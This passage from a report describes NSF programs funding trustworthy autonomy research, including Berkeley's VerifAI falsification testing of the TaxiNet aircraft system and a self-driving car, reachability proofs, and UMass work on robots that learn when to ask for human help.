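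This process differed from co-review because only one NSF program evaluated the proposal, and the solicitation provided for one agency to fund it. CPS also had partner agencies. In the 2017 call, two of them, Homeland Security and Transportation, transferred money to NSF, which made the awards on their behalf. FMitF's second call mentioned possible co-funding from partner organisations.

Agencies also coordinated whole research areas through the federal Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program. Cyber-physical systems and robotics had separate groups there too. The steering group for cyber-physical systems published a vision statement in 2012. Christensen and colleagues welcomed a newer working group for robotics and intelligent systems.

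### Co-review since 2025

Future CoRe may make co-review easier for CPS. NSF accepts proposals at any time but sets common target dates, in September and February, for each cycle of panels, so a CPS officer who wants another Future CoRe program to review a proposal no longer has to wait for that program's annual competition.

Staff shortages could have the opposite effect, because overworked officers have less time to arrange a second review. In a memorandum about restarting panels on December 8, 2025, NSF described a backlog of proposals after a 43-day government shutdown and "fewer people performing more work with less time". The written procedure may also change. Cobb (2026) reports in *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* that NSF has proposed renaming the guide and reorganising its 26 chapters by topic.

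### Investigators' meetings and the CPS Virtual Organization

NSF planned separate annual meetings for the investigators in S&AS, NRI-2.0 and FMitF. S&AS and NRI-2.0 teams had to budget for trips to the Washington area to report their progress and demonstrate their technology. The NRI-2.0 meetings were also for industrial partners and the sponsoring agencies. FMitF's 2024 call required each research project to send at least one investigator from formal methods and one from the field where the methods would be applied. NSF hoped the meetings would help build a new research community.

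The CPS and robotics communities did share a website. The CPS Virtual Organization (CPS-VO), an online hub for CPS researchers, also hosted material from robotics investigators' meetings. For example, *Assured Autonomy*, a file about autonomous systems that people can trust, is filed under the 2021 NRI meeting, within the pages for a 2023 meeting of investigators from the NRI and the core robotics program. The shared site made it easier for each community to find the other's work, but it does not show that CPS investigators attended the robotics meetings.

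NSF still uses the site to reach CPS applicants. CPS-VO's *NSF CISE Future CoRe Solicitation* (2025) provides the slides from an August 28, 2025 webinar in which Dubey, Ralph Wachter and a third presenter introduced the merged program. Wachter had been a CPS contact since at least the 2017 call.

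## What research on trustworthy autonomy did the programs fund?

NSF funded mathematical proofs of safety, simulations to find failures, tests on real vehicles, and machines that learn when to ask for help. The clearest example of work supported by more than one program is software that finds failures in autonomous machines and helps engineers fix them. Sanjit Seshia and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, developed it with a CPS grant and almost certainly an FMitF grant.

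### The Berkeley grants

The CPS grant was for VeHICaL (Verified Human Interfaces, Control, and Learning for Semi-Autonomous Systems), a Frontier project that started in September 2016. CPS-VO's *VeHICaL* (2018) lists Seshia as the lead investigator, with four colleagues. They studied cars and drones that share control with a person, and wanted guarantees about the combined system, including the rules for switching control between person and machine. According to Grantome, a commercial database of research grants, Berkeley's award (number 1545126) was worth $3.59 million and ran until August 2022. The project had two other awards, 1544714 and 1544924.

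The FMitF project, "Formal Methods for Machine Learning System Design", ran from 2018 to 2022. Neurotree, an academic genealogy site that also copies grant abstracts, lists the half led by Somesh Jha and Xiaojin Zhu at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The researchers planned to apply formal methods at every stage of building a machine learning system, from choosing data to monitoring the system in operation, and to produce a toolkit for cyber-physical systems. They would judge a neural network by its effect on the whole machine, so a misread image would matter if it made a car hit something but might not otherwise.

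Two Berkeley papers from 2020, discussed below, credit VeHICaL and award 1837132, without naming the award's program. The award is almost certainly Berkeley's half of the FMitF project, because its number is close to those of four FMitF awards that Amla lists (1837023 to 1837129) and the subject matches.

### How VerifAI searches for failures

In *Principles for Verified Learning-Based CPS*, a talk to CPS investigators, Seshia (2017) set out the basic question of verification: given a system *S*, an environment *E* and a specification φ, does *S* operating in *E* always satisfy φ? A proof can answer this for every case in the model. But if the system relies on a camera and a neural network, engineers would need a mathematical description of every image the camera might produce, which they rarely have.

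The Berkeley group therefore also looked for counterexamples, cases in which the system breaks the specification. Researchers call this falsification. The group's toolkit, VerifAI, works with Scenic, a programming language for describing environments. For the delivery robot from the earlier sections, the process would go as follows:

1. Engineers write a Scenic program that describes the robot's surroundings as a range of possibilities. It might place a pedestrian 2 to 10 metres ahead, at any time of day, with rain in a third of the tests.
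2. They state a safety property in a precise logical notation, such as "the distance to the pedestrian is always greater than zero".
3. VerifAI picks a specific case, and a simulator runs the complete robot in it, including the camera images, the neural network and the wheels.
4. A monitor gives the run a score, ρ. A positive score means that the robot satisfied the property, and a negative score means that it did not. The size of the score shows by how much.
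5. VerifAI can use the scores to choose the next tests, and it records the failures in a table so that engineers can look for patterns.
6. The engineers generate new training images from the Scenic program, retrain the network and test it again.

The score makes the search more efficient because it distinguishes near misses from comfortable passes, which a "pass" or "fail" result would not. A search algorithm can then concentrate on conditions similar to the near misses.

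A failure found this way shows that the simulated machine can break the rule. Finding no failures is weaker evidence. If 4,000 random runs produced none, engineers could be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below 3/4,000, or 0.075 percent, but only under the conditions in the Scenic program. If the program never generated snow, the tests would provide no evidence about how the machine behaves in it.

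### The aircraft taxiing study

Boeing built TaxiNet, an experimental system for steering an aircraft along a runway, for a project of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the plane is from the centreline and at what angle it is heading. A hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer the plane. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used VerifAI to test TaxiNet in the X-Plane flight simulator (*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, 2020).

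Boeing's main requirement was that the plane stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many tests started the plane up to 8 metres away, so for those the researchers required only that it come within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. A plane that reaches the line in time and then strays by at most 1 metre scores 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. A plane that stays 4 metres away throughout scores 1.5 − 4 = −2.5.

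The tests varied the plane's position along and across the runway, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. The researchers chose the ranges so that a working system could always reach the centreline in time. TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2 percent of more than 4,000 random runs, and the plane left the runway entirely in 9.1 percent.

The researchers identified several likely causes from the recorded scores. TaxiNet performed badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off course at about 1,450 metres along the runway, where a second runway crosses the first and hides its markings. The most surprising failures came on clear afternoons, when the runway was easy to see. The researchers noticed that the plane's shadow entered the camera's view shortly after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations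 disappeared.

They also checked whether the network or the controller was at fault. They replaced the network's estimates with the plane's true position and heading, then repeated the failed tests. The plane passed every time, so the network's errors had caused all of the failures.

The Berkeley team then retrained the network on the same number of images as before, but chose them in three different ways:

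| Version of TaxiNet | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random images from the test scenario | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on images spread more evenly across the scenario | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with more images from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the problems with time of day and clouds, but only partly fixed the problem at the intersection. Even the last version usually strayed several metres from the centreline there, and it did worse than the other two retrained versions on the rest of the runway.

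Adding more images of a known failure could even lower the success rate. When the researchers trained the first retrained network further with 20 percent more images, all from the intersection, its success rate fell from 82 to 73 percent. Using the same number of extra images from the general scenario instead raised it from 82 to 85 percent.

Fremont and colleagues acknowledged that a 14 percent failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, and noted that Boeing never meant to deploy the prototype. The figures describe a small network from 2020 and are no guide to current vision systems. The method could still be used to test newer networks, because it treats the network as a black box. Besides NSF, the funders included DARPA, Toyota and an industry-backed Berkeley research centre.

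### From the simulator to a test track

A simulator can be wrong about lighting, road surfaces or the timing of software, so a simulated failure may never happen in reality. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues measured how well VerifAI's results carried over to a real car. They used a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software, and built a detailed digital copy of a test site in Concord, California.

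In the test scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The tests varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. The car's centre had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre, a limit that accounts for the 2.1 metres between the car's centre and its front bumper.

About 2 percent of 1,294 simulated tests broke the rule. The researchers repeated seven of the tests on the track with a pedestrian dummy, for a total of 23 runs: two that had been unsafe in simulation, three that were marginal and two that were comfortably safe.

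- Of the eight runs of the "unsafe" tests, five were unsafe on the track too, and in one the car hit the dummy.
- Of the fifteen runs of the other tests, fourteen were safe. In the exception, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, although the simulated car had stayed 5.85 metres away.

In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The researchers attributed four of the other five unsafe runs to Apollo's planning software, which kept switching between giving way and going first.

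Simulation was therefore useful for choosing track tests. Setting up the track took about eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day, so nobody could have tried all 1,294 cases there. But the car's behaviour varied between runs of the same test. In five runs of one marginal test, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres.

The team also measured the largest mismatch in position or timing between the real and simulated paths. If engineers can put a small enough limit on that mismatch, a guarantee about the simulated car also holds for the real one. The mismatch was roughly 5 to 11 metres or seconds, much too large for a rule about a distance of 2.5 metres. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

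Researchers have since applied VerifAI to other parts of self-driving systems. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) describes its use in testing software that predicts where other road users will go, and lists an earlier test of a complete self-driving system for an IEEE competition.

### Proofs that cover every case

Other funded projects aimed to prove that systems were safe. Suppose the braking car from the earlier sections is 60 metres from an obstacle and, depending on the road, can brake at any rate between 4 and 8 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second it needs between 29 and 54 metres to stop, so it always stops at least 6 metres short of the obstacle. This calculation covers infinitely many braking rates, whereas a simulator could only test a sample of them.

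Most machines are too complicated for a formula like this. Reachability analysis instead computes a region that contains every state the machine could reach, then checks that the region includes no unsafe state. Keeping the region small is difficult. If it is too large, it may include a collision that could never happen, and the proof fails even though the machine is safe. NSF's *Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a recent $600,000 CPS award for improving such methods.

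VeHICaL also produced a paper on FaSTrack, a method for calculating in advance how far a vehicle could drift from its planned path. The planner then keeps the path at least that far from obstacles. Another part of the project used model checking, an exhaustive search through the states of a simplified model, to find causes of "mode confusion", in which a person misunderstands what the automation is doing.

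The FMitF project on highly automated highway driving, award 1918531, aimed to check safety while the cars are on the road, using information from connected vehicles and continually updated models. Such a check can account for the actual traffic, but it has to finish in time for the car to react.

*Assured Autonomy*, the 2020 workshop report in CPS-VO's robotics archive, gives several reasons why proofs have had limited effect on autonomous machines. These machines work in places that engineers only partly understand and that change unpredictably, and learning can make them unsafe or very hard to analyse. Engineers also often lack a clear, usable requirement to prove that the machine meets. TaxiNet was easy in this respect because Boeing could state its main requirement as a distance in metres.

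### Robots that learn when to ask for help

The S&AS project closest to these questions was "Reliable Semi-Autonomy with Diminishing Reliance on Humans", which ran from 2017 to 2020. Shlomo Zilberstein and Joydeep Biswas led it at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. According to Neurotree's copy of the abstract, the project's main goals were to keep the machine safe even if human help arrived late and to reduce how much help it needed over time. The team planned to use campus robots, a driving simulator and, with Nissan, autonomous vehicles. It was a "foundational" project. In the second S&AS call, NSF expected grants for such projects to range from $300,000 to $600,000.

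Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, developed a method that closely matches these goals. Zilberstein and Biswas are both co-authors, and two other co-authors worked at a research lab of the Renault-Nissan-Mitsubishi alliance, so the S&AS grant probably paid for some of the work. The machine has four levels of autonomy:

- no autonomy: a person carries out the action
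- verified: the machine proposes an action and waits for approval
- supervised: the machine acts while a person watches and can take over
- unsupervised: the machine acts alone

For each situation, the machine learns how often people approve, reject or override its actions. It then chooses its action and level of autonomy together to reach its goal at the lowest total cost, including people's time.

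Suppose the delivery robot often has to cross a certain road. Asking for approval takes 3 units of a person's time. Crossing under supervision takes 1 unit, plus 10 more if the supervisor has to take over. If the supervisor takes over with probability *p*, supervision takes an average of 1 + 10*p* units, which is less than 3 when *p* is below 0.2. The robot should therefore keep asking until it has good evidence that people would take over in fewer than one crossing in five.

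To get that evidence, the robot has to try crossing under supervision, which could be dangerous. The researchers added a safeguard called gated exploration, in which a person must give permission before the robot tries a level of autonomy that its current rules forbid. They analysed mathematically how the learning converges, tested the method in simulated delivery and driving tasks, and integrated it with a prototype autonomous vehicle.

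The method depends on the quality of human supervision. Basich and colleagues treat the highest level a machine can handle without overrides as its "true competence". If supervisors overlook a hazard, the machine will overestimate its competence. The four-level version also has no human feedback at the unsupervised level, so a machine at that level would need another way to detect worsening conditions.

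Zilberstein and Biswas continued this research in a project on robots that can explain how confident they are and why. The University of Texas at Austin's *Introspective Autonomy* lists robots on two campuses and a Nissan autonomous vehicle as test platforms.

A second S&AS award, IIS-1723995, supported research on teams of robots that users could call on for different jobs, such as monitoring wildlife or crops. Boston University's *Autonomy as a Service* lists Calin Belta as the university's investigator. The project combined a way to describe tasks to the robots with tools to keep them safe while they worked.

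### Safety around people

In the NRI-2.0 call, NSF asked for research on operating robots safely in complex environments. The call does not list the grants that followed or their results, so the NRI's contribution to trustworthy autonomy is harder to document than that of the other three programs.

Besides VeHICaL, CPS funded another project on people and autonomous machines, "Cognitive Autonomy for Human CPS". This five-year project at several universities began in October 2019. Oden Institute's *$5.5 million NSF Project with Topcu's Group* (2019) describes the aim as autonomous technology that adapts to how people really behave and that novices can learn to use much faster. CPS-VO's *Cognitive Autonomy for Human CPS* gives September 2025 as the end date for the University of New Mexico's share.

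### Recent work

The Berkeley tools are still in use. GrantEngine, a commercial site that copies award abstracts, lists an NSF grant of up to $477,000 (number 2441334) whose investigators plan to test their methods with Scenic, CARLA (a driving simulator) and real hardware connected to a simulation. CPS-VO's *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts* describes another NSF award to Berkeley, 2514748, which ran from October 2024 to October 2026. A "contract" is a statement of what a component guarantees if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. The project aimed to check such contracts at design time and while the system runs.

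Scenario-based testing has become its own research field outside Berkeley. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) combines OpenSCENARIO DSL, another language for describing driving scenarios, with automated reasoning and runtime monitoring. It describes exhaustive testing on real roads as costly, impractical and dangerous. Zilberstein has also found support outside NSF. Schmidt Sciences lists him under its program on the science of trustworthy AI (*Shlomo Zilberstein*).

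NSF later ran *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (NSF 23-562) with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures to address the same concern that a fixed set of tests covers too few cases. NSF announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million, including one at the University of Virginia to find rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails and then improve the software.

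### Why the awards are hard to count

The total for CPS as a whole depends on whether awards or projects are counted. Dubey and colleagues count 1,424 CPS awards from 2009 to 2025, while an archived copy of the CPS-VO website from September 2023 lists 804 projects. The different dates explain some of the gap, but universities working together on a project also often receive separate awards. CPS-VO's *VeHICaL*, for example, lists three award numbers for that project.

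A single grant can also have two numbers. Amla's presentation lists Yasser Shoukry's early-career project on AI-controlled physical systems as 1845194, while CPS-VO's *Decision Procedures for High-Assurance, AI-Controlled, Cyber-Physical Systems* lists it as 2002405 and places it at the University of California, Irvine. The numbers probably differ because the grant moved with him from another university.

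Program labels are also a poor guide to what the awards studied. In 2019, NSF was funding verification of large neural networks under Software and Hardware Foundations, explainable machine learning under FMitF, and Shoukry's work under an early-career label. Many CPS awards had nothing to do with autonomy. NSF planned 15 to 25 awards in the second S&AS competition, but that figure was a forecast. To count the awards for trustworthy autonomy reliably, someone would have to read the abstracts across all these programs and merge the records that belong to the same project.
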